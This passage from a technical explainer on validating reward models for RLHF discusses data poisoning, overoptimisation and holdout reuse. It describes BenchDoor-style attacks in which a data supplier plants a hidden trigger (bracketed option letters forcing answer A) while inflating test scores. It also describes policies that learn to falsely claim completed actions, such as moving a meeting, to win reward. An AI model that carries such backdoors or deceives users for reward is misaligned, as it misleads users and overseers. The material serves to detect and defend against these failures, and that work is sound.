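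The researchers also looked for prompts whose responses fell into two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards. This method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained "can you", and the method found only 56% of the prompts that did.

A better validation set would include responses from models with different training, and from people where possible, so that quality is no longer tied to the policy's habits. But if the other models rarely use the feature, there may be too few informative pairs, so evaluators still need matched pairs for any feature they suspect. They should also keep some responses from the policy itself, because the reward model will have to score responses like these during training.

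A clean reward model can still reinforce a bias in the policy. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which preferred the version without the word "AI" in matched pairs. When these models chose among the altered policy's responses, they still made the word more common, because the responses that contained it were better. A preference check on the reward model could not have found this fault because it was in the policy.

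### One supplier for training and validation

A supplier who controls both the training and validation sets can deliberately introduce the same error into both. Unlike the attackers in earlier sections, who could poison only the training data, this supplier can also make the poisoned data appear to improve the model.

BenchDoor is Wu, Hong and colleagues' name for attacks that plant a hidden behaviour in a model while raising its test score. They tested five arrangements, which differed in what the attacker controlled and how the developer used the data. In three of them, developers trained on poisoned test questions or paraphrases of those questions. The researchers tried each arrangement on three language tasks with two small models, and scores on the released test rose in all 30 configurations. On new inputs containing the attacker's cue, the models behaved as the attacker wanted between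 82% and 100% of the time.

When the attacker controlled both the training and test sets, the developer still followed good practice and never trained on the test set. In the MMLU version, the attacker added one of four equivalent instructions to each ordinary question, chosen according to whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. Because the same rule applied in training and testing, a model could find the answer from the instruction without understanding the question. Separately, some training examples taught the model to choose A whenever the option letters appeared in brackets.

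The two models' scores rose from 62.8% to 99.2% and from 56.1% to 99.8%. The models showed the hidden behaviour on 99.2% and 100% of new questions with bracketed letters. The test contained no examples of this behaviour, so reading every test question would not have revealed it. A careful reader might have noticed that the instructions varied, but each one was harmless by itself.

Controlling both sets produced gains of 14.8 to 46.8 points across all three tasks. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not measure whether developers would adopt data because of such gains. Jumps to nearly 100% would make many developers suspicious, but an attacker could add the shortcut to fewer questions and accept a smaller gain.

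These main tests used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers tried preference pairs once, using direct preference optimisation and poisoning only the training data, and the hidden behaviour appeared on at most 30% of new prompts. They did not test an attacker who controls both the training and validation preferences.

It seems possible in principle for a supplier to begin most of the better responses with the same harmless phrase in both the training and validation sets. A reward model that learned the phrase would then look very accurate. RewardBench has an accidental version of this flaw. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that the preferred answers to RewardBench's mathematics prompts appear in a box, while the rejected ones appear under a heading. A model that prefers boxes could rank those pairs correctly without checking the mathematics.

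Buying the validation set from a separate supplier makes this attack much harder, because the attacker can't put the same cue in both the training and validation sets. Developers should also write some pairs themselves. If a reward model scores 95% on the supplier's pairs and 70% on comparable pairs from elsewhere, something about the supplier's set probably reveals which responses are preferred. Putting all responses into a common format before scoring removes simple cues, but not those in the choice of topic or argument.

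Separate contracts don't guarantee that two vendors work independently, because both may use the same subcontractor or have the same language model draft their responses. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to disclose their subcontractors and any language models they use for drafting.

### Choosing models on the same pairs

Even a clean validation set that was kept out of training can lose its independence if evaluators consult it too often. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a reward model with the same true accuracy, and any two versions differ in correctness on 10% of pairs. If the team scores all of them on 1,000 pairs, the highest score will typically be about 1.8 percentage points above the average by luck alone, and that advantage should disappear on new pairs.

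The error can grow much larger when each decision builds on earlier results. Imagine 500 rules that each choose a response by tossing a coin. The team scores every rule on the same 1,000 pairs, reverses the choices of any rule that scores below 50%, and lets all 500 vote. After the reversals, each rule scores about 51.3% on these pairs. The small advantages add up, and the majority vote scores about

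Φ(0.8 × √(500/1,000)) ≈ 71%,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. On new pairs the vote would score 50%. The team needed only a yes-or-no answer about each rule, whether it scored above one half, to create an apparent gain of 21 points. With 10,000 pairs, the same procedure would reach only about 57%.

In adaptive overfitting, a team uses validation scores to choose training settings, data filters and stopping points, and each choice can fit the model a little more closely to chance features of that validation set. The corrections for multiple tests described earlier work when the list of comparisons is fixed in advance, but here each result affects what the team tries next.

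Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this loss of independence with purely random data. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features whose relation to the label looked similar in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest relation in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

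Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks for the average of some measure, such as accuracy, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout result was similar.
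3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise and the limited answers make it hard to fit a model to the particular examples in the holdout set. In the experiment with random data, the program's answers stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried real information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

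For preference validation, the training average in step 1 can't come from the suspect training labels. The corruption the evaluators are looking for may make those labels differ from the clean ones, so the program would keep finding large differences and soon exhaust its budget. The team should instead divide the clean pairs at random into a working half, which it can examine freely, and a sealed half, which it can use only through the program.

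The method is also too coarse for many preference checks. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points, so an answer could be off by about that much, but evaluators may be looking for a drop of one point. Their proof would require an even larger threshold.

A related method in the same paper answers yes-or-no questions and limits how many can reveal a problem. Its guarantee allows roughly

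τ²n / ln m

such answers, where τ is the acceptable error, n the number of sealed pairs and m the total number of questions. With 2,000 pairs, 100 questions and an acceptable error of five points, the limit is about one. With 20,000 pairs it is about ten. In practice a set may survive more use than the guarantee covers, but nobody can promise that it will. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another approach that returns only yes-or-no answers and works for a wider range of questions.

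### Custody and rotation

The simplest way to limit queries is to give the sealed pairs to someone outside the training team. This custodian runs the models and reports whether each one passed, but keeps the individual pairs and the scores for each stratum private. A log of every request lets reviewers see how often the team has consulted the set. Repairs take longer because developers can't see which pairs failed, though they can use the working pairs to investigate.

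Outsiders also need to know who can see the sealed set and who paid for it. Wu, Hong and colleagues point to FrontierMath, a mathematics test with hidden questions. Its creator, Epoch AI, didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the test until after OpenAI had announced its own results on it. This shows why secrecy alone isn't enough for outsiders to trust a result, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused the questions.

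Rotation limits the damage from leaks and repeated use. A team with 2,000 sealed pairs might replace 500 of them at each release and move the old ones to the working set. The new pairs may be easier or harder, so the custodian has to score the reference model on them too. Comparing results on the 1,500 older pairs and the new ones also tests for overfitting. If the new model beats the reference only on the older pairs, the team may have tuned it to them. But the comparison is imprecise, and fresh expert labels are expensive.

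For a release decision, the team should keep one more set unused until the end. This set works as a final test only if failure has consequences. Suppose a fault has a 20% chance of escaping detection on each attempt. If the team makes only superficial changes after each failure and tries again on new pairs, the faulty model has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing within three attempts. The team should set the number of attempts in advance and explain what it has repaired before the custodian opens another set.

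## Does a good score predict how the trained model will behave?

A reward model can pass a check on correctly labelled pairs kept out of its training data and still produce a bad policy. The check uses a fixed set of responses, but training the policy changes what it writes and favours whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses unlike any in the validation set. The check doesn't detect scoring mistakes on those new responses, even though they can determine what the policy learns.

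### A perfect score and a bad policy

Take the request to move a meeting to 10 AM, and suppose the assistant can respond in only four ways:

| Response | True quality | Reward model's score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting to 10 AM | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Asks which meeting the user means | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Moves the meeting to 2 PM | 0 | 0 | 19.9% |
| Falsely claims to have moved the meeting and told everyone | −1 | 4 | 0.1% |

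The reward model has 100% accuracy on the validation pairs, which contain only the first three responses. Even if evaluators drew the pairs at random from the starting model, only about one in 500 would include the false claim.

The formula in the first section gives the best policy for any β, the price of moving away from the starting model. A lower β means harder training:

| Policy | False claims | Average score | Average true quality |
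|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| β = 1 | 1.1% | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 9.1% | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| β = 0.25 | 85.5% | 3.71 | −0.57 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces wrong times with right ones. With harder training, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The reward model is the same in every row, so its validation accuracy stays at 100%.

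The training method also matters. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, can make a response at most n times as likely as before. With n = 32, the false claim appears about 3% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its scores, has no such limit.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports a similar fault in real reward models. They strongly favoured the worse response in a test pair. The better response admits to not knowing the answer and suggests a Google search. The worse one claims to have done the search, then gives a fluent but subtly inaccurate account of US presidential elections. The mistake may have occurred because people wrote both responses, whereas the training pairs contained only text from language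 models.

An earlier version of their assistant was overoptimised. Many policies gave exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question; for example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These policies scored near the top of the range in the comparison data for harmlessness, but only in the ordinary range for helpfulness. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

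### How closely accuracy tracks the outcome

Measuring the link between accuracy and policy quality requires a true standard, and nobody has one for human preferences. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models as stand-ins. They trained ten from the same language model on the same preference data, with a different share of labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the true standard while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which made 90 combinations. For every combination, they measured the copy's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

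share of gain = (quality after training on the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training on the standard − starting quality).

If training on the standard raises average quality from 1.0 to 3.0 and training on the copy raises it to 2.5, training on the copy produces 75% of the gain.

The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the share of the gain it delivered was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more accurate copy always delivered more of the gain. More accurate copies tended to deliver more, but copies with similar accuracy sometimes delivered very different shares.

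The PPO figure is also uncertain, since an appendix gives 0.48 for the same reward models and settings. Adding a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model raised that figure to 0.67. This fits the toy example, because a policy that moves less keeps writing responses like those in the validation set.

Accuracy would be a better guide if reward models made only simple random errors. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing high-scoring responses then partly selects for lucky noise, so true quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in score. Wen and colleagues calculated this fraction numerically, but a standard result for the normal distribution gives it exactly:

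true gain / apparent gain = cos²(π × accuracy),

where π is the number 3.14 and accuracy runs from 0.5 to 1. A reward model with 70% accuracy keeps 35% of its apparent gain, one with 80% keeps 65%, and one with 90% keeps 90%. Under these assumptions, true quality never falls, however strict the selection.

Several of the best-of-n results did not fit this curve. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell as selection became stricter. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every copy, even though some of those copies were about as accurate as some in the first case.

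Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense for best-of-n, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Flipped labels can ruin calibration without changing that order.

Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Five responses form ten pairs, so part of the gain may come from having more data. When the researchers held the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt still generally worked better than adding prompts. When they held the number of paid comparisons fixed, adding responses per prompt helped for best-of-n but did not clearly help for PPO.

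The choice of pairs mattered too. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, while for PPO they compared a very good response with a middling one. PPO changes the policy more, so its result depends more on telling good responses apart. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the mathematics results, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding prompts, but PPO showed no such pattern.

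The experiment may make accuracy look more useful than it is. The standard and its copies all came from the same language model and were trained on the same pairs, so they probably shared many blind spots, some of which human judges wouldn't have. In a further best-of-n test, the correlation was much lower for reward models trained on different portions of the data than for those of different sizes trained on the same data.

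### Correct labels and failed robots

Reward models can also fail when the labels are right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots' attempts at a task. They used the true reward to label the comparisons, so the labels contained no rater bias. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

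| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the face from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score the direction instead of the distance to the mouth. It correctly ranked feeding above spilling the food, but it scored moving the spoon towards the back of the head even higher. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

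The policies failed even though they had been trained successfully to score highly on the learned reward. In the reaching task, the failed policy averaged 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4.

The test pairs came from the same kinds of attempts as the training pairs, so they rarely included a spoon behind the head. A few pairs that did would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to imagine the problem or watch the trained robot first to know to add them.

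A higher test score did not reliably lead to a better policy either. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy produced bad policies, and in some cases performance fell as validation accuracy rose. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speeds of the robot's joints, greatly improved the reaching policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. These were small simulations, so their success rates don't predict how well chatbots will do. But a chatbot's reward model can also learn a shortcut that works on every validation pair and fails on what the policy writes later.

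### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks everything correctly can hold training back. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. In the simplest version, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and training pushes that number with a strength of

probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

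Without the false claim, the three other responses in the meeting example have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.3, and the push towards the 10 AM response is 0.5 × (2 − 1.3), or 0.35. With scores of 2.00, 1.99 and 1.98, the order is the same but the push is only 0.0035. Putting all scores on a common scale doesn't always solve this, because a reward model may already spread its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never writes.

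Razin and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general result. Let V be the variance of the scores over the responses the starting policy writes. The time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

however accurate the reward model is. If V falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles.

They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a reward model as the true standard. To make a reward model that was perfectly accurate but poor for training, they shrank the gaps between the standard's scores without changing their order. Policies trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models, the best of which correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of responses from the starting policy.

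After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models and deliberately included the squeezed one, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. The researchers note that other sets of reward models can give a different result.

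Slow training is also a less serious problem than training in the wrong direction. With longer training, the policies trained on the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. The squeezed reward model would have been ideal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the responses are ranked.

The source of the responses made a large difference to reward model accuracy in these experiments. A reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy being trained. One trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66% of the policy's. Reward models that were much more accurate on other models' pairs than on the policy's were less effective for training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

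Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking test responses from the starting policy. Of the four language models they sampled from, the starting policy gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. One likely reason for the lack of a consistent benefit is that their reward models differed only in flipped labels, so a reward model that did well on responses from one source probably did well on the others.

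The best reward model can also change with the policy. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models, none produced the largest improvement in all of them. The reward model whose scores varied most raised the policies' scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. A team that changes its starting model therefore can't assume that its existing reward model will work as well as before.

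### Evaluations designed to predict results

Accuracy seems to be a better predictor when human judges decide which policy is best. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose training pairs for nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the copies with direct preference optimisation and put them on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, where they collected 12,190 votes. They then compared the results with the reward models' scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a collection of tests.

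Accuracy on comparisons by Arena users predicted the votes better than any other measure the researchers tried. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its tests and the votes. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the researchers had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in those scores to compare with the votes.

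With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many measures on the same nine models and reported the best. The test pairs and the final votes also came from the same site. Labels from the people who will later judge the policy have an advantage, but they carry the same biases as those later judgments. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlation fell slightly.

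The correlation rose to 0.80 when each reward model was judged mainly by the prompt categories where it did worst, instead of by its average. The proposed explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any category. This is another reason to score strata separately and pay attention to the worst one.

The overall pattern had clear exceptions. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work by Frick, Li and colleagues, gives reward models' accuracies on hard prompts. One reward model scored 62.4% and another 59.1%, yet the policy trained with the less accurate one had the higher Arena score, 1200 against 1176. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though these differences were within the margin of error.

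The experiment used one starting model, training pairs that came from that model, and one training method. It did not include reinforcement learning, which might have moved the policies further and exposed other weaknesses.

Two benchmarks from 2026 are also said to predict results, but the evidence for them is weaker. Ma and colleagues call their test of personal preferences a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The test's scores had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier tests of personal preferences. But the comparison covered only six reward models, and with that few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

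Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, built a test for simulated therapy that runs over six sessions. They report that scores on the test correlated positively with the quality of later counselling dialogue under best-of-n sampling. Accuracy was also more informative for best-of-n sampling in the flipped-label experiments. The preferred responses all came from the source therapy cases, while language models wrote the rejected ones with deliberate, subtle faults, so a reward model might gain accuracy by recognising where a response came from. The labels seem sound, because the majority vote of three practising therapists matched them on 96% of a sample of 200 pairs.

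### Following the policy as it changes

Validation pairs drawn from the current policy can reveal faults that the original set misses. In the toy example, suppose evaluators sample pairs of different responses from each policy and label them correctly. The reward model ranks 99.7% of pairs correctly for the starting model, 94% for the policy at β = 1, 43% at β = 0.5 and less than 1% at β = 0.25. Its score on the original validation pairs stays at 100% throughout. The fault becomes easier to find as it does more harm, so a team that collects fresh pairs at several stages has a good chance of stopping in time.

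Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected fresh comparisons to improve their reward models. In each round, they asked crowdworkers to compare new responses from their best policies, added the results to the old data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because trained policies tend to write less varied responses, they collected comparisons from several policy versions at once.

The later reward model correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the original data, 70% of pairs that included best-of-n selections, and 67% of pairs from the newer policies. The reward model may be at fault, but accuracy could also have fallen because good responses are harder to tell apart. Testing a reference model on the same fresh pairs would help separate the two explanations.

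Fresh comparisons also improved training. In a controlled experiment with equal-sized datasets, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on newer responses. But teams need to set aside some fresh prompts for validation before they retrain.

Scoring policies with a second reward model is a cheaper way to detect problems between rounds of labelling. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but the second model's scores were lower later on, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit faults in the first. Larger reward models were more resistant to this.

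The researchers call this test inconclusive because both models may have the same faults. This is a serious limitation when the training labels are suspect, because if the raters share a bias, both models will learn it and their scores could rise together. If the team has enough trusted comparisons from different raters, training the second model on those would make the test more informative.

The team also needs to evaluate the policy itself. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The policies improved considerably, but the crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to the change in the policies' outputs.

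When feedback is corrupted, the most useful comparison is between the new policy and a reference model. Raters see one response from each without knowing which model wrote it. If they have no preference, each model should win half the time. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 785 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900, using the earlier sample-size formula with 0.25 in place of the share of disagreements. Raters need to apply the same trusted standard used for the validation labels, because ordinary users may like the faulty behavior, as GPT-4o's trial users did.

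Evaluating the policy directly is slower, and it doesn't show whether a fault came from the reward model learning the wrong preference or from the policy's own training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends combining both kinds of evaluation for this reason. It also points out that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model, so a low validation score doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

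### When the language model provides its own reward

A language model trained directly on preference pairs is both the reward model and the policy, so the check tests the same model that people will use. There is no second stage in which a policy can exploit a separate reward model's mistakes. But the check measures how well the model ranks existing responses, not the quality of the responses it writes for users.

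A model can rank responses accurately without being able to produce correct ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues trained language models on a puzzle where a correct response is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The models' implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than separate reward models did, but the same language models produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

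As in the first section's meeting example, a correct response can score higher than an incorrect one and still be unlikely. The researchers proved that a model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response, the trained model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct one.

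Implicit rewards also respond differently to unfamiliar text. The researchers trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six language models, and measured their average accuracy:

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

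The implicit rewards did worse than the separate reward models on chat but better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics instead, both ranked about 97% of similar test pairs correctly. On a second mathematics set with differently written solutions, the separate reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, which is close to guessing.

Direct training raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of a response that makes the same point in other words. A separate reward model scores a response using an internal representation of the whole text, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Evaluators should therefore compare an implicit reward only with another implicit reward. Otherwise they could mistake a ten-point gap between an implicit reward and a separate reward model for damage from bad labels.

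Fresh pairs from the trained language model are still useful, especially if they include several wordings of the same answer. But a high score on them wouldn't show how often the model writes the better answer, so evaluating its responses directly matters even more here. Some developers may also use the implicit reward to train another policy. That policy can exploit mistakes in the implicit reward, as it could with any other reward model. It may also learn more slowly, because the implicit rewards in these experiments left smaller gaps between responses' scores than the separate reward models did.
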